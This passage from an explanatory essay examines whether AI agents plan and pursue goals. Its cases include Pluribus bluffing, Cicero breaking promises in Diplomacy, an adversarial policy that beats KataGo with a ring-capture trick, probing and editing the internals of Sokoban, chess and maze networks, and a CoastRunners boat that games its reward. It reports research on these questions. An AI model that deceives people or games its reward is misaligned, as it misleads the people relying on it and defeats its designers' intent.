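It is less clear that a hider models the seekers. The moves and countermoves developed over millions of games, as the training algorithm strengthened whatever worked against the current opponents. A trained hider may lock ramps because it predicts that seekers will use them, or because it has learned to start every game that way. One could test this by pairing trained hiders with seekers that never learned to climb. Hiders that could tell the difference should eventually stop locking the ramps, while hiders with a fixed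 routine would continue, like the maze agent that kept collecting keys it did not need.

### Bluffing without intent to deceive

Bluffing, or betting on a weak hand as though it were strong, follows from simple arithmetic about how to avoid losing money, even though it also looks like a clear case of deception.

Suppose there is £10 in the pot. Ann holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Bob holds a king. Ann can check, in which case they compare cards and the higher one takes the pot, or bet another £10. If she bets, Bob can fold and give her the pot, or call by matching the £10, and then they compare cards. Ann should always bet with the ace. What should she do with the queen?

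If Ann never bluffs, Bob learns to fold whenever she bets. She then wins £10 with the ace and nothing with the queen, an average of £5. If she always bluffs, Bob learns to call every time, so she wins £20 with the ace and loses £10 with the queen, which also averages £5. Her best plan is to bluff with half of her queens. A third of her bets are then bluffs, so if Bob calls, he wins £20 a third of the time and loses £10 otherwise, which averages to zero, the same as folding. Ann averages £7.50 whatever Bob does. Bob's best reply is to call half the time, because then Ann can't gain by bluffing more or less often. This pair of plans is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their plan alone.

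When Bob calls half the time, Ann's bluffs win £10 as often as they lose £10, so she makes nothing from the bluffs themselves and would do just as well to check with a queen. She gains from bluffing because it forces Bob to call some of her bets when she has an ace. This works even if Bob has no false beliefs. Ann could tell him that exactly a third of her bets are bluffs, and he still could not do better.

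Libratus, which beat professionals at two-player poker, and Pluribus, which beat them at six-player poker, found their bluffing frequencies by a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Programmers did not have to tell them to bluff, or how often. With this method, the program plays against copies of itself and, for each situation, tallies how much better each other action would have done. It then chooses actions with larger tallies more often. In Ann's case, the tally for betting rises whenever she checks a queen and Bob would have folded to a bet, and the tally for checking rises whenever Bob calls her bluff. Averaged over many hands, she ends up bluffing with about half her queens.

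This method provably approaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It has no such guarantee with six players, but the results have been good. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where the work began, Pluribus beat 13 professionals, five at a time, over 10,000 hands. Each had won more than a million dollars at poker. In another experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost.

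Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* quotes Noam Brown, one of Pluribus's makers, explaining that the program knows an opponent would fold if it bet only on good hands. The calculation depends on that fact, but it does not require Pluribus to work out what anyone is thinking. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm state that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies. They explain that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness becomes exploitable in turn, and that existing methods need too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

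Pluribus's bets reveal little about its cards, and it achieves this without modelling any individual opponent. If intending to deceive means choosing an action in order to give someone a false belief, there is no need to ascribe that intent to Pluribus. The same may be true of a human professional who has memorised the right frequencies. Some good players probably do bluff this way, without thinking much about their opponent.

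### Promises in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private conversations before each turn, then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. Survey participants attributed more agency to Meta's program Cicero than to any other AI system in the survey. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that it scored more than double the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

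Cicero models its opponents, an ability that Pluribus lacks and that remains uncertain in the hide-and-seek agents. Its planning component predicts each player's likely moves from the state of the game and the players' messages, then chooses a plan, which a language model turns into messages. People designed this arrangement, including the step that uses the other players' probable intentions, while training on human games and self-play produced the predictions and the wording.

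Accounts differ on whether Cicero misleads. Meta AI describes conversations based on carefully chosen plans, which often benefit both Cicero and the other player. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game* says the agent learned by itself "to balance deception and honesty".

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a broken promise can have several causes. Suppose that Cicero, playing France, promises England that it will stay out of the English Channel, and then enters it. Cicero's plan at the time may have been to stay out, and it may have found a better plan after hearing from Germany, which would make it unreliable rather than deceptive. Or the language model may have produced a reassuring sentence with no link to the plan, because human players write such sentences, including when they are lying. The promise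 would be misleading in the full sense only if the plan already included entering the Channel and depended on England leaving it unguarded.

The game record shows only Cicero's promise to England and the move it made. To establish that Cicero used the promise to deceive England, one would have to check whether the message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, and whether that plan would have looked worse if England had not believed the message. The second check matters because a program can send a false message without using its effect on the listener. Cicero's planner considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not work out how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It therefore could not plan a deception that would take years of game time to work, but this limit did not rule out a short one.

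### The blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The most serious evidence against taking strategic play at face value comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did.

The adversary also uses Monte Carlo tree search, except that it predicts KataGo's moves with a copy of KataGo's network. An ordinary self-play program predicts its opponent's moves as if it were choosing them itself. The adversary trained only on games against KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win.

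Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat the Go-playing system KataGo, and it first succeeded by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and the adversary arranged the board so that KataGo passed when the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. Because these wins could seem like a technicality, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained the adversary again.

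The new attack involves ordinary captures, in which a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary makes a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, which a human amateur would take, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last point and captures the whole ring.

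This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo's protected network when KataGo played without search. KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches with 4,096 visits per move, which means following about that many lines. The adversary still beat the standard version at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search lowered the adversary's win rate only slowly, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

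The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The same player also won after giving the bot nine free stones. The adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other superhuman programs, which it had not trained against, but human players have since used the same idea to beat a range of programs.

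For most of a losing game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before KataGo loses the ring. The adversary also meets two of the more demanding criteria for strategy better than most of the systems above. Its designers gave it a model of its particular opponent, and it creates a position that this opponent misjudges, then exploits the error. It does this without language, and it shows no more sign of an intent to deceive than Pluribus does.

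### Attempts to remove it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

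In one defence, an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. The other defence changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that it might judge the safety of a group by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attacks against each defended program.

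| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

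The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the ring attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 65,536 visits, and that the new adversary's win rate against the nine-round version fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues always found an attack that worked, often using a small fraction of the computation spent on training the defended program. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, which a person would find equally easy to deal with but KataGo had to learn more or less one by one.

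Because the transformer has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program trained only against itself never faces strategies it would not use. In theory, idealised self-play approaches an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not reach one. Methods closer to those used in poker, or training against a varied population of opponents, might do better. As of late 2026, however, no published defence seems to have made a top Go program secure.

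Poker-playing agents are also vulnerable to some attacks. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents, most of them on small versions of poker, against an adversary that could remove some of their available actions. Choosing which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with more training. This test is less fair than the one in Go, where the adversary could only place stones or pass like any other player. But it also suggests that agents trained by self-play depend heavily on the conditions they trained in.

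### Whether KataGo is pursuing victory

One answer is that KataGo is trying to win but misjudges the position. Its moves would make sense if it really had a 99% chance of winning, much as the language model in the grid often made moves that were right on its inaccurate internal map. The effect of search supports this reading, because the further KataGo looks ahead, the better it judges the critical positions and the less often it loses.

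The other answer is that KataGo pursues the kinds of positions that led to wins in self-play, rather than victory itself. The adversary created positions of this kind that led to a loss, and KataGo still played into them. Langosco and colleagues similarly separated the goal from what had accompanied it in training when they moved the coin. KataGo's slow progress against new kinds of ring fits this reading quite well. So does the "gift" attack, in which KataGo lets its opponent take two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, so it is hard to name a mistaken belief that would make the move sensible.

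The complete KataGo program seems better described as pursuing victory with a blind spot. Its hand-written search scores finished games by the actual rules, so it explicitly searches for victory, and when it detects the coming capture, its estimate and choice of move change. The CoinRun agent had no such check and ran past a coin in plain view. The blind spot limits the range of positions in which KataGo can pursue victory effectively, and that range turned out to be narrower than its results against professionals suggested.

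The network by itself is a harder case because its value output is a single number that reflects both what counts as good and what the network has registered about the board. A network that aims at winning but misreads rings would give the same number, and choose the same moves, as one that aims at positions resembling past wins. If the two descriptions agree on every position, no set of games can distinguish them, so any further evidence has to come from the network's internal activity.

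## Plans and goals inside the network

A network can produce the same chess moves as a planner by using a large store of reflexes, which need not be memorised positions. A rule such as "if a knight can attack the king and queen at once, consider moving it there" requires no look-ahead and applies in countless positions, including ones the network has never encountered. Testing a network on unusual positions sometimes shows whether it plans, but a planner may fail the test because it misread the board, and a network that relies on reflexes may pass because they are broader than the experimenter thought.

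Researchers can learn more by examining the network's activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it turns a board position into a move. They can record every number, then rerun the same position with a single number changed to see what happens, which nobody can do with a brain. They have done this in detail for an agent that pushes boxes, the network of a leading chess program and the maze agent that looks for cheese.

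### Reading and editing activity

Suppose researchers want to know whether a box-pushing agent's activity already contains the direction in which it will push a box off a particular square. They let the agent play thousands of levels and record its activity at every step. After each level, they know what happened on each square, so they can label the earlier recordings "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". They train a probe to predict the label from the recording. If the activity at a square consists of 32 numbers, the probe has 32 weights for each label. For each label, it multiplies the numbers by the weights and adds up the results, then picks the label with the highest total. They then test the probe on new levels.

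A high score does not show that the agent's activity contains a plan, because the probe might be computing the answer itself. Researchers therefore train a second probe on something that cannot contain the agent's plan, such as the board itself or the activity of an untrained network. If the first probe does much better, the information was already in the agent's activity. The agent might still never use that information, and the same doubt applied to the map that Arghal and colleagues read from their language model.

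Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network's internal activity affects its output. In chess, researchers take a position that the network solves and make a small change, such as removing a pawn, so that a different move becomes best. They run the network on both positions and save the activity. Then they run the original position again, but replace the activity at one square and one layer with the activity saved from the altered position. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move for the original position, the activity they replaced contained information the network used to find that move.

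Researchers usually measure this effect as a drop in log odds, where the log odds of a move with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A drop of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, while a drop of 0.55 lowers it only to 37%.

A direct intervention is a stricter test, because the researchers have to predict what the network will do after an edit. The probe's weights for "left" point in the direction in which the activity tends to differ when the agent is going to push left. Adding them to the activity should therefore make the agent push left:

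new activity = old activity + the probe's weights for "left"

If the agent then pushes left, the pattern helps control its behaviour. Researchers also use a cruder edit called ablation, which sets part of the activity to zero, and then check what the network can no longer do.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area with walls.

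*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the agent that later researchers studied, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its designers deliberately chose a general network with no built-in planner, so that it could learn to plan through ordinary model-free training if planning helped. The version in these studies has three layers with memory and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. The trained agent solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This resembles planning, but a complicated set of reflexes might also benefit from extra time.

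The DRC is convenient to study because its activity has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that the DRC plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

One set of probes learned to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another learned to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off each square. Both predictions cover the rest of the level. Probes that read the agent's internal activity did far better than those that read the board. Also giving a probe the activity for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square in the activity for that square.

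When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. Several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a longer route replaced an initial short one because something blocked the short one. In others, the agent's plan switched one of the boxes to a different target. Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. This is the weakest part of their evidence because it consists of examples rather than counts.

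To test whether the agent acts on the arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the weights for a single direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the levels that tested the agent's own path and 80.6% of those that tested a box's path. Random edits of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. Although the edit marked only the first step of the long route, the rest of that route then appeared in the agent's plan in the examples the researchers show. The levels were simple, and the researchers made 25 of each kind by hand, then turned each set into 200 by rotation and reflection.

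In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test on a DRC with about 1.3 million parameters. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and tried to change individual moves. In the table, the prediction score combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. In the last column, an edit is a success if it could make the network take at least one alternative move that did not immediately get a box stuck.

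| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The routes of the boxes clearly help to determine what the agent does, and the probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The third row shows that probe accuracy can be misleading. The researchers could read the next box from the agent's activity fairly well, but editing that information rarely changed anything. Anyone looking only at the prediction scores would have concluded that the agent used the identity of the next box more than its own direction of travel.

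### Pacing before a push

Standing still for six extra steps at the start raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent had previously put its first box on a target about four steps too early. The plan represented in its network also became longer and more accurate during the wait.

The agent often gains time to plan by walking in a small loop, returning to where it started without touching a box, although each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. The agent's plans were worse than usual when a loop began, with a prediction score of 51 compared with 68 at the same point in other levels. They improved by 0.96 points per step during loops, compared with 0.60 at other times.

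This could still be a coincidence, since any agent that paces at the start of a level will have a poor plan at that moment. Two further experiments make that unlikely. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early loops disappeared. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents paced much less and often stood still instead, spending about as many steps on the two combined as the original agent spent pacing. Some pacing has nothing to do with planning, though, because the agent also walks in circles after it has made a level impossible to solve.

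The loops look like a strategy in that the agent gives up something now for a later benefit. Unusually, the benefit is entirely internal. After a loop, the agent is in the same place on the same board but has a better plan.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked this out partly by reading the network's weights. Each layer has 32 numbers per square, and each of these, taken across all the squares, forms a map of the board called a channel. The researchers found that 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers hold routes. For example, high values in a "box right" channel mark the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right, so the plan can be read without a probe.

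Suppose a box can reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. The network first marks short pieces of path next to the box and next to the target. Its weights then lengthen each piece by a few squares per tick, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, and favour straight lines over turns. Where a piece of path runs into a wall, the network produces a negative value. The same weights that lengthen paths carry this value back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route. If both routes remain, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other at the square where the box stands, and only the slightly stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between these two channels, both routes stayed active.

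This account explains why extra computing steps help. A long route takes many ticks to connect, and an agent that moves too soon acts on an unfinished route. The researchers also used it to extend the agent's abilities without retraining. When they made the path-lengthening weights 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level.

The researchers tested the importance of the 59 path channels by erasing the information those channels had carried over from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

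Editing the channels directly also worked better than editing through probes, raising the success rate for the agent's own direction from 20.7% to 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the earlier probes had mixed the path channels with others that merely correlated with them. The network was therefore using some of the information that seemed unused in the 2024 experiments. The probes had located that information badly, so a failed edit is weak evidence that a network doesn't use the information it targets.

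It is less clear whether the agent searches. In the 2024 study, an algorithm counted as search only if it generated several plans, evaluated their predicted outcomes and selected the best. The researchers could not find a value attached to each plan, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search in this sense. The 2025 account describes something in between, in which fragments of path compete square by square and their strength works rather like an estimate of value.

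On that basis, Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They add that its internal values differ from its reward. The reward penalises each step, but the strength of a path does not depend on its length. The agent prefers short routes because they usually connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Someone who reserves the word "optimiser" for systems that compare complete plans could reject the label. The evidence that the agent represents a plan does not depend on the label, because the routes inside the network encode where the boxes will end up, and editing them changes where the boxes go. This answers part of the objection that goals are only an observer's interpretation, since the edit has the same effect regardless of who is observing.

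### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program similar to AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off its search and studied the network alone. Their paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, gave the first evidence of look-ahead inside such a network. The network still plays well without search, with a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. Any look-ahead has to happen during a single pass through its 15 layers. The network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so an ability to look ahead would have helped it in training.

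The network has separate activity for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information from one square to another. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move in the activity for the square where the piece will land. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should already affect its choice of the first move.

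The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not require look-ahead, and those that Leela failed to solve. This left about 22,500. Patching the square of the third move in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. Patching the most important square in each puzzle that was not part of the first move, the third move or the alteration to the board reduced them by an average of only 0.55.

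One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square, as we would expect if a later move helps decide the present one. When the researchers set to zero only the number that controls this link, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A fall of that size lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

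Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. A rook head, for example, links a square to those a rook could reach from it. In the puzzle above, the researchers would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, so that the network could not register what a rook there would attack. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece in this way reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is hard to explain by reflexes that respond only to the current board, because the rook has not yet reached h4.

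A probe on Leela's network could predict the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. This figure applies only to puzzles that have a single best line and that Leela solves, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. Sacrifices were also overrepresented in this selection. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere.

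Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied later moves in the same network and found effects of the fifth and seventh moves, the seventh being the player's fourth turn. The effects are weaker for more distant moves. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though still better than the same probe on an untrained network, and seven moves appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

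Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz also chose 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two promising first moves a probability of about a half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network weighs the two lines against each other. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single solution.

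The evidence about the opponent's replies is harder to interpret. Cruz could read the replies from the network's activity, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The network may use this information in a way that patching misses, or hardly use it at all. In many puzzles the reply is obvious, so the network may not need to store it separately.

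The importance of a future move also depended heavily on the type of position. The head that links the third move to the first does so mainly when the opponent has just captured on the first move's square, and it is especially important when checkmate is near. The same head responds to similar patterns later in a line, so it has learned something more general than a rule about the third move, though this could still be a rule about a certain pattern of squares. The experiments show that Leela represents steps of a plan and that these representations affect its choice of move, but Cruz acknowledges that they cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

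### When look-ahead loses

A network can work out a good move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by feeding the activity of each of Leela's intermediate layers into the final stage that chooses a move. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped computing at that layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end. The researchers call these "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 that met the same difficulty requirements as the 23,601 that the network solved.

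The network evidently still calculates the correct line in puzzles it fails to solve. To check whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them and got much the same results. The square of the third move was unusually important, the same attention head carried information back from it, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, the network gave the correct first move a final probability of only 5.8%, and cutting the single link between the squares of the first and third moves reduced this to 1.0%.

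The network usually played a safer move instead. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. When they edited the activity near the end of the network to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

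This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the edit did more than recover solutions the network had already found. On a general set of puzzles, the edited network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to have aggressive solutions, so making the network more aggressive would raise its score even on puzzles where no layer had found the solution. On the same set, the edit caused 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

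The training objective did not call for the safe moves either. The network was trained to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. These positions had probably never come up in training, and a preference that suits most games seems to have carried over to positions where it throws away a win, much as running right carried over in CoinRun. The full program solves the forgotten puzzles when its hand-written search is switched on and given enough time.

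Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a stranger case in a newer and stronger Leela network. White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a different move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but deleting the internal signal that registers it had almost the same effect.

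Lin and colleagues attributed the hesitation to an overestimate of White's need to defend. They also identified signals that mark which squares the opponent's rook protects. Copying one of these signals to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, reduced the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 9.3%. These signals describe the present board, so this position is not evidence of a plan or a represented target. In another position, however, they traced a chain of look-ahead like the one Jenner and colleagues had found.

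KataGo's losses do not show whether its network misread the board or pursued the wrong kind of position. Leela's "forgotten" puzzles suggest another possibility, that one part of a network finds the winning line but another part outweighs it. A researcher who found only the part that looks ahead would predict the wrong move in every one of these puzzles.

### The maze network and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a version of Langosco and colleagues' maze mouse trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes that forced it to choose between the cheese and the corner, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

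Using three distances in each maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps to get there. A planner trying to reach the cheese as soon as possible would go by the number of steps, because cheese behind a wall may be near in a straight line but a long walk away. The result suggests that cheese attracts the mouse partly because it is close in a straight line.

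About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Eleven of them had high values where the cheese was. To test whether these eleven affected the mouse's choice, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with activity from other mazes. The replacement changed the most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly because they carry the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry something else as well.

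The researchers then chose a place in the maze and set a single number there in one of these channels to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the chosen place. It was harder to send to places far from the route to the top right corner, so the corner still influenced where it went. The researchers measured success by the average probability of each step along the path to the chosen place. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they did not find.

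The researchers also recorded the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar edit for the corner increased the corner's pull, but subtracting it did not reduce that pull. Subtracting the cheese edit and adding the corner edit at the same time produced both effects.

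Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as a representation of the mouse's goal. That is reasonable, but the experiments also fit a more modest description, that the channels represent where the mouse sees cheese. Turning a thermostat's dial and holding a warm hand against its thermometer both change what it does, but only turning the dial changes its goal. Setting a number in a cheese channel may be more like warming the thermometer, since the mouse then behaves as if it saw cheese in a new place and is as attracted to cheese as before. The researchers also found that subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese.

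The channels therefore show that the network represents a target, meaning a place that it encodes and steers towards. The experiments did not test whether it also represents a route. The mouse could reach the target without one if it had learned which way to turn at each junction for a target in a given direction. The edit that strengthens the corner comes closest to changing the goal itself, because it changes which of two targets the mouse heads for without moving either.

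### Limits of looking inside

These methods can detect information that a network hardly uses and overlook information that it does use. The second error can occur, for example, when several parts of the network carry the same signal and the others compensate when an experimenter removes one. Lin and colleagues found this in Leela, where deleting any one of three signals about a bishop had only a weak effect on the checkmate, but pushing hard against all three reduced the checkmate's probability from 28.8% to 0.7%.

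An edit can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal play. In the Sokoban experiments of 2024, strong edits sometimes made the agent act at random, and edits to one square left contradictory information about the route on the other squares. A precise success is therefore more convincing than a failure, because random damage might stop an agent from solving a level but would rarely make it solve the level by the long route the experimenter had chosen.

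It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond these networks. Researchers chose the DRC because it already behaved like a planner, and they tested Leela on puzzles where it was likely to look ahead. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

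All of these networks also keep the layout of a board or maze in their activity, so researchers knew roughly where a future move or a piece of cheese would appear. A pricing algorithm or a recommender has no board or maze, so to look for a plan in one, researchers would first have to guess what it might be planning, such as a price rise that a rival will follow or a change in what a user likes, and then collect enough examples to train a probe.

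## Aims that nobody specified

Most of the evidence about pricing algorithms and recommenders comes from their behaviour, which sometimes has results that nobody asked for, such as prices that stay high without any agreement between sellers. A system may be steering towards such a result, or producing it as a side effect of steering towards something else. The result may also come from several systems and people reacting to one another, with none of them steering towards it.

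### The boat that never finished

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

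Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want, such as circling a lagoon to hit targets in a boat race instead of completing the course. Suppose the game lasts two minutes and the course has 30 targets worth one point each. A boat that completes the course gets at most 30 points. If a lap of the lagoon takes eight seconds and hits three targets, a boat that stays there gets 45.

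The CoastRunners agent optimized the objective it was given. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets made circling the optimal policy, so better training would only have improved the agent's circling. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, but the agent ran past the coin that would have earned it.

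Rewards for intermediate steps can be designed to avoid this problem. DeepMind notes that such rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning they depend only on the change in some measure of progress. A boat would then lose as many points for moving back as it gained for moving forward, so a full circle would earn roughly nothing.

What the trained agent steers towards is less certain. It may seek points wherever they are, or it may have learned a routine for that lagoon. If the three targets stopped reappearing, an agent seeking points should leave to find other targets, while one following a routine should keep circling. OpenAI did not report such a test. The fires and crashes are side effects in either case, because they did not stop the boat from getting a high score.

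### Two sellers in a simulated market

Pricing algorithms can produce an unwanted result even when each is rewarded for its own profit, as its owner would choose. In the best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which two algorithms sell similar products. In each period, both algorithms set their prices at the same time, customers choose one of the products or buy neither, and each algorithm receives its profit as its reward.

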